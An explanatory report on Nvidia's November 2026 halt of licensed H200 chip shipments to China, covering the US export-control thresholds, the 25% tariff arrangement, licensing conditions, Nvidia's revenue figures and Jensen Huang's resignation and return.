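# Nvidia's halt of H200 chip sales to China and the 25% arrangement with the US government

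## Nvidia's chips and the US export rules

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest designer of processors for artificial intelligence (AI), announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China. The US government had agreed in January to license those sales, on condition that the chips passed through the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and the company has no current plans to ship more.

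The H200 is the best of Nvidia's Hopper chips and the most powerful Nvidia processor that the United States has licensed for sale to China. Whether selling it was a good bargain for the United States depends in large part on how powerful it is and on the measure US officials use to decide when a chip is too powerful to sell.

### What an AI processor does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a processor multiplies incoming data by the weights and adds up the products, billions of times for each word the model produces. Training uses the same arithmetic, plus a step in which software adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. The multiplications are simple and most do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary computer processor.

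Chipmakers advertise the speed of this arithmetic, but buyers also pay for memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. The weights sit in memory beside the processor, which cannot multiply a number until that number arrives. For some jobs, bandwidth therefore matters more than arithmetic speed.

To write one word for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. Nvidia gives the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, so the reading takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The processor therefore spends nearly all of its time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would barely shorten the user's wait.

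Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request. This takes memory capacity as well as bandwidth, because the chip must hold every user's text at the same time. Comparing the H200 with the older H100, also a Hopper chip, roughly shows the effect of memory alone, because Nvidia's data sheets list the same arithmetic speeds for both. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second. Nvidia reports that the H200 is 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on Llama 2 70B, a model of the size in the example above. Some of that gain comes from the larger memory, since Nvidia ran 32 requests at a time on the H200 and only 8 on the H100.

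These are the seller's preliminary figures, for a task that suits the chip. Training would gain less, because the chip uses each weight it fetches for many calculations and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

The speed of the link between chips also matters, because the largest models do not fit on one processor. Operators spread them over many processors, which constantly exchange results. The H200's link carries 900 gigabytes per second. Link speed was a major factor in the first US controls and a much smaller one afterwards.

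### Export licences and total processing performance

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named customer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, issues licences for AI chips. A company that needs a licence may still be able to export, depending largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it rejects an application unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve it, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its own facts.

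To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

The 2 is there because the industry usually counts one multiplication and one addition as two operations. Data sheets already include it, so the score is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip typically does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, though less precisely, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale. For example, a chip scores 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

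There is a trap in applying this to the H200. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which would give a score of nearly 31,700. But that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips over zeros when the weights contain them in a regular pattern. Lenovo Press, the technical publishing arm of the computer maker Lenovo, lists both speeds and shows that the one without the shortcut is half as high, at about 989 trillion. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity. So the sum is

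989 × 16 = 15,824,

or roughly 15,800. The 8-bit figures lead to the same place (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

The H200's score is more than three times 4,800, the level at which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a licence for any AI chip bound for China. In January 2026, the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they score under 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to a list of conditions. The rule lists the H200 as an example, and the chip is about a quarter below both limits.

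The table compares the H200 with related Nvidia chips. The H100 and H200 figures come from the data sheets. The figures for the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, and the B200, a data-centre chip from the later Blackwell generation, are rounded from commonly cited ratings.

| Chip | Generation | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | US review of sales to China since January 2026 |
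| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Hopper | about 2,370 | 4.0 | Case by case |
| H100 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 3.35 | Case by case |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Case by case |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |
| *Limit for case-by-case review* | | *21,000* | *6.5* | |

The H200 does arithmetic between six and seven times as fast as the H20. (*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, an essay on an online forum, puts it at six times.) The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H200. The gaps in memory are much smaller, and the H20 beats the H100. With the 70-billion-weight model above, an H20 would write words for a single user faster than an H100 could, despite having less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. Total processing performance does not include memory, so it understates how well the H20 runs models,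 though not how well it trains them.

The score also describes only one chip, and a buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking. BIS has recently begun to apply the same unit to whole data centres. A rule in force since 19 November 2026, two days after Nvidia's announcement, covers remote access, in which a customer rents chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

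### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first general US control on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, and the part covering the chips themselves took effect two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the control by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its own citizens. It also cited Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the armed forces and makes it hard to tell what a product is for. This helps to explain why the chip control applied to the whole country and not just to a list of military buyers. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial.

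Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more on an earlier version of total processing performance and its link to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. A designer could therefore keep all of the arithmetic speed, slow down the link, and sell the chip in China without a licence. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800.

BIS closed that route a year later. Its new rule, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. BIS had also concluded that chips below the old threshold were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, so it added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a lot of processing power for its size could now need a licence even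 if its total was modest.

The rules set two bands for data-centre chips. The upper band covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more, and any that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Exports of these chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The lower band covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A company could export these to China without applying for a licence, but it had to notify BIS first and give officials 25 days to object.

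Nvidia (2023) announced the H200 on 13 November 2023, four days before the new rule took effect. The chip would have needed a licence for China under either version of the rule, because it far exceeded the performance threshold of 4,800 and its link was 50% faster than the 2022 threshold. Nvidia therefore had no realistic prospect of selling the H200 in China for the chip's first two years.

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. It kept Hopper's architecture and fast memory but gave up most of the computing power. The chip's performance score is about 2,370, just over 1% below the 2,400 limit. Because the score is still above 1,600, the chip must also meet a density limit. A Hopper chip measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of roughly 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the lower band would have applied. Nvidia could therefore ship it with neither a licence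 nor a notice. BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth for chips of this kind, and Nvidia took full advantage of that.

Chinese companies did not want Nvidia's export chips at first, but by early 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* recounts. For this kind of work, the H20's memory made up for its slow arithmetic.

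On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without adding a new threshold to the published rules. As a result, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

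The effective ban lasted only a few months. By late July, the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China, Fortune (2025) reported. In August, President Donald Trump announced that the government would grant the licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. On sales equal to those in the quarter to April, that share would have been about $690 million.

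Until then, the US government had decided export licences on security grounds, and applicants could not pay for one with a share of their sales. The H200 arrangement of 2026 kept the payment but raised the rate to 25%, for a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance. It also replaced the share of revenue with a tariff on chips entering the United States.

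## How the 25% arrangement worked

The 25% arrangement rested on two documents that took effect on 15 January 2026. A BIS rule moved the H200 to case-by-case review, and a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on the chip when it entered the United States. Neither document mentions the other, but their effects combined. The easier review applied only to chips exported from the United States, and Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China had to be shipped to the United States first, where the government collected the tariff.

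### From announcement to law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China, according to AsiaOne. President Trump agreed after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The offer also covered the MI325X, an AI chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

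Trump's stated reasons were economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes his promise that the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the agency's reasons in a January press release. He said that export controls should evolve with technology while protecting national security, and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". BIS had justified its 2022 controls by what China might do with the chips, but Kessler's statement put more weight on how the sales might help American industry.

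Accounts differ on who made the deal. AsiaOne calls it an agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, while Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits Huang and Trump. Whatever the two governments said in private, the United States alone issued the rule and the proclamation. Neither requires China to let the chips in, which became important once Beijing began to restrict imports.

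The December announcement also did not specify how the government would collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a fee on exported chips was legally risky. A tariff on imported chips had a more familiar legal basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security.

On 22 December the Commerce Secretary sent Trump the report of a Section 232 investigation into semiconductors. It found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The Secretary recommended trade negotiations and an immediate 25% tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips, with broader tariffs to follow once the negotiations ended. Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January.

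### The conditions on seller and buyer

The H200 fell well within the BIS rule's limits of 21,000 for total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. According to the rule's summary, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This excluded any new chip Nvidia might design to sit just under the limits, as it had with the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required nine certifications with each application. If the applicant neither supplied them nor promised to supply them before export, BIS went back to a presumption of denial.

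Several of the certifications protected American customers. Nvidia had to tell BIS how many H200s it had shipped for use in the United States, provide the chip's specifications, and explain any changes to them. It had to show that exports to China would not delay any American order for H200s or Nvidia's other advanced chips. It also had to certify that making H200s for China would not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

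That last condition is very demanding if read literally. Technopolis News notes that Nvidia had a backlog of demand for newer chips such as Vera Rubin in November 2026. A company with such a backlog might struggle to prove that none of the capacity used for its H200s could have gone to better chips. The rule leaves some room for interpretation because it lets applicants consider "normal lead times" when judging whether an American order is late.

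There was also a volume cap, which BIS expressed in total processing performance:

performance exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × performance shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

The formula compares shipments of the same product to China and the United States. Every H200 has the same score, so the cap allows one chip for China for every two shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by the time it applied, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The American total counts every unit since the chip first went on sale, so Nvidia's earlier H200 sales gave it an allowance from the first day. AMD's MI325X sales created a separate allowance for that chip. The rule set no fixed limit on the total computing power China could receive from all these products.

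Nvidia also had to certify that the chips were not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No company or person on the relevant US blacklists could take part in the sale or use the chips by remote access. The Chinese buyer had to explain how it screened its own customers, and Nvidia had to describe the physical security at the site.

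If the buyer planned to rent out the chips' computing power, Nvidia also had to list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. The buyer could not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with a user not listed on the licence unless BIS agreed. It also could not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

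Much of this information had to come from the Chinese buyer through Nvidia. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications using methods it thought appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections of Chinese data centres. American officials would find it much harder to catch a false statement about a remote customer than one about the number of chips sold in the United States.

For the last certification, an independent laboratory had to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity before each shipment left the United States. The laboratory had to have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in the seller or the buyer. It could choose a representative sample from the batch instead of testing every chip. BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and any exporter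 using that laboratory would then lose access to case-by-case review until it found another.

Testing of this kind can show that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but not who will use it, which was the main worry behind the original controls. The requirement did guarantee that the chips entered the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in a legal journal, notes that the chips would presumably become subject to the 25% tariff when they arrived for the laboratory tests.

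BIS left the old policy in place for chips shipped directly to China from Taiwan or any other foreign location. It also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. As a result, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could hope for a licence to install H200s in Beijing but had little chance of one for its own data centre in Malaysia.

### Ten buyers and 879,000 chips

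The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, AsiaOne reports. All three run large online services, and Alibaba and Tencent are also major sellers of cloud computing, so the conditions on remote users were relevant to them.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. The total includes both companies' products, so it is not a count of H200s. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

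Other evidence confirms that far more H200s were approved than delivered in the first half of the year. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A licence allowed Nvidia to ship but did not oblige the company to ship, the customer to buy or Beijing to admit the goods.

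It is less clear how carefully BIS examined the applications. The Information, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Such pressure would not prove that officials skipped checks, but case-by-case review protects security only to the extent that officials can take their time over a doubtful application or refuse it.

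### How the tariff singled out chips for China

The proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines the taxed chips by two narrow performance ranges and does not name China, Nvidia or the H200. The first range covers chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers chips with a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names the H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips the tariff covers.

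The ranges are so narrow that they exclude Nvidia's other Hopper chips. The H100 matches the H200 in processing, but its memory bandwidth is too low. The H20 falls short on both measures. Both chips would still have needed a licence for China, but this tariff would not have applied to them when they passed through the United States.

The proclamation has a long list of exemptions, without which the tariff would also have hit American data centres. Importers owe no tariff on chips for large US data centres, defined as sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Chips for repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector in the United States are also exempt, as are chips for any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks would strengthen the American technology supply chain. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section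 232 tariff* therefore describes the tariff as one on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

The arrangement worked because the proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff. Under drawback, US customs ordinarily refunds nearly all of the duty when a company imports goods and then exports them again. H200s on their way to China would otherwise seem to qualify, but the exclusion let the government keep the money after the chips left.

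The BIS rule may also have prevented importers from avoiding the duty by using a foreign-trade zone. US law treats these zones as outside the country's customs territory for tariff purposes, so importers can hold goods there without paying duty and then send them abroad. But BIS required the laboratory tests to take place in "the customs territory of the United States", which appears to exclude testing in such a zone.

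### One shipment from Taiwan to China

For example, Nvidia might want to sell an approved Chinese buyer 1,000 H200s with a declared value of $30,000 each (a round number for illustration). Nvidia first applies to BIS for a licence and sends in the certifications, including what the buyer has told it about security and remote users. BIS and the other agencies that review licences then approve or reject the application.

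TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the chips in Taiwan. They travel to the United States, where the importer declares them to US Customs and Border Protection. The batch is worth $30 million and no exemption applies, because the chips are going to China. The importer owes

25% × $30 million = $7.5 million.

The chips then go to the laboratory. Its staff choose a sample, measure it and certify that the chips match the description in the licence application. Nvidia forwards the certificate to BIS and can now export the batch.

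From there the chips may go to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, so under those rules they have arrived. But the buyer still needs them to clear customs on the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne.

If Chinese customs turns the batch away, the importer does not get its $7.5 million back. Under the 25% arrangement, the duty was due when the chips entered the United States, before anyone knew whether they would reach the customer, so Beijing's import restrictions put that money at risk as well as the sale. The 15% charge on H20 sales was to be a share of Nvidia's revenue, so it would have been owed only if a sale took place.

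### Who paid, and how much

The importer is legally responsible for paying a US tariff, but the proclamation does not specify whether that is Nvidia or a company that handles the goods on its behalf. Nvidia could absorb the cost out of its profit or pass it on to the Chinese buyer by charging a higher price.

Passing on the full cost would take a larger increase than 25% if customs taxed the price that the Chinese buyer paid. In the example above, Nvidia would keep $22.5 million from a sale at $30 million. To keep the whole $30 million it would have to charge $40 million, because the tariff would then be $10 million. In general,

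price needed = amount Nvidia wants to keep ÷ (1 − 0.25),

which is an increase of one third.

The tariff is a percentage of the value declared to customs, which may be lower than the final price. US customs normally starts from the price in the sale that brought the goods to the United States. The last sale here is to a customer in China, so the declared value could come from an earlier sale, such as one from a manufacturer to Nvidia or between two Nvidia subsidiaries. The declared value could also be higher than the price of the chips alone, because the tariff covers certain computers and computer parts that contain a listed chip. The duty on a complete server would be based on the value of the whole server.

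Nvidia's sales allow a rough calculation of the government's revenue. If customs taxed the full $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that the company sold to China in the quarter to October at their sale price, the tariff came to

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million.

The $600 million is best read as an upper estimate of the tariff on that quarter's sales. If the declared value was half the sale price, the tariff would have been $300 million. Any H20s or H100s among the "licensed Hopper products" would reduce it further, since neither chip falls within the taxed ranges. The $600 million is a calculation, because reports of the halt included Nvidia's sales but no official figure for the tariff collected. Earlier quarters probably added little, given Kessler's testimony in July.

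The government may have collected more than $600 million since January, because that figure may leave out tariffs on the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, the price would have been $4,000 each, but H200s sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the stored chips are missing from that quarter's sales, perhaps because Nvidia or an intermediary still owned them, or the reported number is too high. If the chips passed through the United States under the January rule, the importer owed tariff on them whether or not anyone had bought them. At a declared value of $30,000 each, the tariff would be $4.5 billion. No such sum appears in the coverage of the halt, so the government may not have received it.

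### The rule and the tariff after the halt

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping left both documents in force. Under the proclamation, the tariff continues until the government expressly reduces, changes or ends it. Trump had asked the Commerce Secretary for an update on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, so that he could decide whether to modify the tariff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls in the same week as the halt, but it did not repeal the January policy on H200 exports. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, limited remote access and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also tightened checks on chip factories and formally repealed most of a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days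 of the Biden administration. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described its target as data centres in third countries.

Days after Nvidia's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips bound for China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The January rule and the tariff therefore both appear to have been in force in late November. Nvidia could have resumed shipments under any licences that were still valid, and AMD could keep using the same route for the MI325X.

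## The November 17 earnings call and the change of chief executive

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, announced the halt on the company's 17 November earnings call. She had been interim chief executive for five days, since Jensen Huang resigned. Kress said licensed Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October and that "we are no longer shipping" the products there, AsiaOne reports. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

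Kress also said that Nvidia's guidance, its published forecast for the next quarter, included no licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia had already left Chinese sales of data-centre processors out of its August forecast, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), but then sold $2.4 billion worth. Investors therefore could not have learned from the forecast alone that shipments had stopped, but they did learn it from Kress's statement.

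The written forecast is slightly broader than what Kress said. It assumes no "Data Center compute revenue from China", according to the press release reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). "Compute" here means processors and the systems built around them. Neither statement rules out sales of networking equipment or gaming chips, so the halt was not a full withdrawal from the Chinese market.

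Kress also did not make clear when the last shipment left. Nvidia's new quarter had begun on 26 October, about three weeks before the call, and some chips may have shipped in that time.

### The size of the sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. Of this, $107.6 billion came from data-centre products. The licensed sales to China were therefore a small part of the business:

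$2.4 billion ÷ $115.8 billion ≈ 2.1% of all revenue

$2.4 billion ÷ $107.6 billion ≈ 2.2% of data-centre revenue.

At that rate, Nvidia takes in $2.4 billion about every two days. China mattered much more to the company in early 2025, when the H20 alone brought in about a tenth of its revenue.

The effect on profit was probably smaller still. Nvidia's gross profit, its revenue minus the cost of making its products, was 74.8% of revenue. The margin on the licensed chips may have been higher or lower, but at that average they would have earned about $1.8 billion in gross profit. If Nvidia paid the whole tariff itself, at the upper estimate of $600 million, about $1.2 billion would have been left, out of a total gross profit of nearly $87 billion.

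For the quarter that ends in January 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, or between $126.1 billion and $133.9 billion. The quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. If licensed sales to China had continued at the same weekly pace, they would have added

$2.4 billion × 14 ÷ 13 ≈ $2.6 billion,

which is less than the forecast's own margin of error of $3.9 billion.

The extra week also makes Nvidia's growth look faster than it is. The middle of the forecast is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

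Analysts had expected less, forecasting $109 billion for the quarter just ended and $125 billion for the next one, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. Nvidia beat the first forecast by $6.8 billion. If the analysts had left China out, as the company's August guidance did, the licensed sales would account for about a third of that surprise. In that case, they may have mattered more to investors than their 2% share of revenue suggests.

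Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Revenue in the last three quarters of the current fiscal year should total about $342 billion (the two reported quarters plus the middle of the new forecast). Five extra percentage points of growth are therefore worth more than $17 billion a year. At the latest quarter's rate, the licensed sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion.

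Much of Nvidia's growth comes from newer products. The company has begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Kerravala writes that the largest cloud companies put it into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

All these comparisons use Nvidia's actual sales, which were small, but the halt also meant giving up the chance of much larger ones. The United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and ifeng reports that each could buy up to 100,000. A million chips at the illustrative price of $30,000 would cost $30 billion, more than twelve times what Nvidia sold in its best quarter under the arrangement. Beijing's import restrictions made sales on that scale unlikely in 2026, but Huang presumably had such sales in mind when he lobbied for the licences.

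### Sales in each quarter since January

Kress gave a dollar figure for H200 sales to Chinese customers in the latest quarter. In August she had said only that such sales were less than 1% of data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89 billion, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026), so the sales were below $890 million.

The figure for the months before that is inferred from Kessler's July testimony to Congress. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that deliveries had begun by then, but only in very small numbers.

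| Period | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January to 26 April 2026 | Little or none | Close to zero | Inferred from Kessler's testimony |
| 27 April to 26 July 2026 | Under $890 million (H200 only) | Under 1% | Kress in August |
| 27 July to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | Kress in November |
| 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | None forecast | None forecast | Nvidia's guidance |

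The second and third rows measure slightly different things. In August Kress spoke of the H200, while the November figure covers all licensed Hopper products and could include some H20s. However, licensed sales in the third period were at least 2.7 times H200 sales in the second, so H20 sales would have to be very large to account for the increase.

Reports of deliveries fit this increase. Ifeng reported on 27 August, a month into the third period, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. By November several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about that many, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia stopped shipping just after its best quarter under the arrangement. Sales may have collapsed in the three weeks before the call, but the figures up to 25 October show no sign of a decline.

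### Huang's resignation

Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, lost his job within a week. On 8 November the company's independent directors opened an inquiry into his relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman who had worked for Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that US authorities were investigating. Martin (2026) writes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that US officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese spy. The board supported him at first. Three days later, the New York Times reported that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him.

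On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Kress became interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer. The board said it would look for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. It also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips.

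The announcement praised Huang but did not explain why he had left. According to Kerravala, Jones said on the earnings call that the resignation had followed the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct".

Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not disclosed the affair with Alice Huang to the board, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). He also acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's AI chips to China, though this was not an admission that he was involved. Nvidia stated in a regulatory filing the next day that senior managers had failed to report their relationships as company policy required.

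The claim that Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence is still an allegation, based on press reports of what US officials believe. Nvidia's directors are still examining whether Jensen Huang's relationship with her broke US law or company policy. They are also examining his alleged relationships with Nvidia employees. AsiaOne mentions two such employees.

The inquiry has expanded to cover Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide sales, and his relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). Investigators are also checking whether anyone breached export controls.

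### Huang's return

Huang said publicly on 17 November that he was willing to come back. On the earnings call a few hours later, Jones replied that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He declined to take questions about the resignation or the inquiry. Euronews reported the refusal to reinstate Huang in *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).

The refusal lasted about two weeks at most. Huang was chief executive again by the time he appeared before the Senate committee on 3 December. ABC News describes him as "recently reinstated". Kress signed the next day's regulatory filing as chief financial officer, so she had been interim chief executive for no more than three weeks.

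The new management was temporary, and Huang, who had wanted the sales, is back in charge. This affects how much weight to give the change of leadership in explaining or predicting Nvidia's policy on China. Caixin wrote on 18 November that the new management was clearly more cautious about the Chinese market than Huang had been. That was a reasonable reading at the time, because the company announced the halt only five days after he left.

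But Huang may have less freedom than before. The directors are still investigating him, and in November the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. He has also lost his US Energy Department security clearance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it was revoked after Huang resigned and that there were "no plans" to restore it, ABC News reports.

### The share price and the late quarterly report

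Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 36% in the month before the earnings call, according to Oreskovic. A Caixin headline on 13 November described a plunge after the resignation, but the monthly figure also covers the start of the inquiry and other market moves in those weeks, so it cannot be used to measure how much Huang's departure cost shareholders.

Before Huang resigned, companies that resell Nvidia's products told Martin's publication, CRN, that a few customers were worried about the security implications of the inquiry and that at least one was holding back a purchase.

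The shares rose by more than 2% in evening trading after the results came out on 17 November. This recovered little of the loss, since a 2% gain takes a share that has fallen from $100 to $64 back to about $65. The rise also doesn't show what investors thought of the halt, because they learned of it on the same day as the strong results, the higher forecast and Huang's offer to return. The halt gave them little reason to sell, because licensed sales to China were 2% of revenue and the August guidance had already left them out.

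The shares fell again on 4 December, by 7.8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Nvidia had told the US securities regulator that it could not file its 10-Q on time. US-listed companies must file this detailed quarterly report, which includes full accounts and a discussion of risks. Nvidia usually files it on the day of its results, but in November it postponed the filing to "the coming weeks". On 1 December Kress was still telling investors that the company was "well into completing" it. Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006.

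The company blamed the delay on "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, which are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia wrote in the filing that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". According to Dina, investors could also no longer rely on earlier assurances about the company's controls, including an audit of them by the accounting firm PwC.

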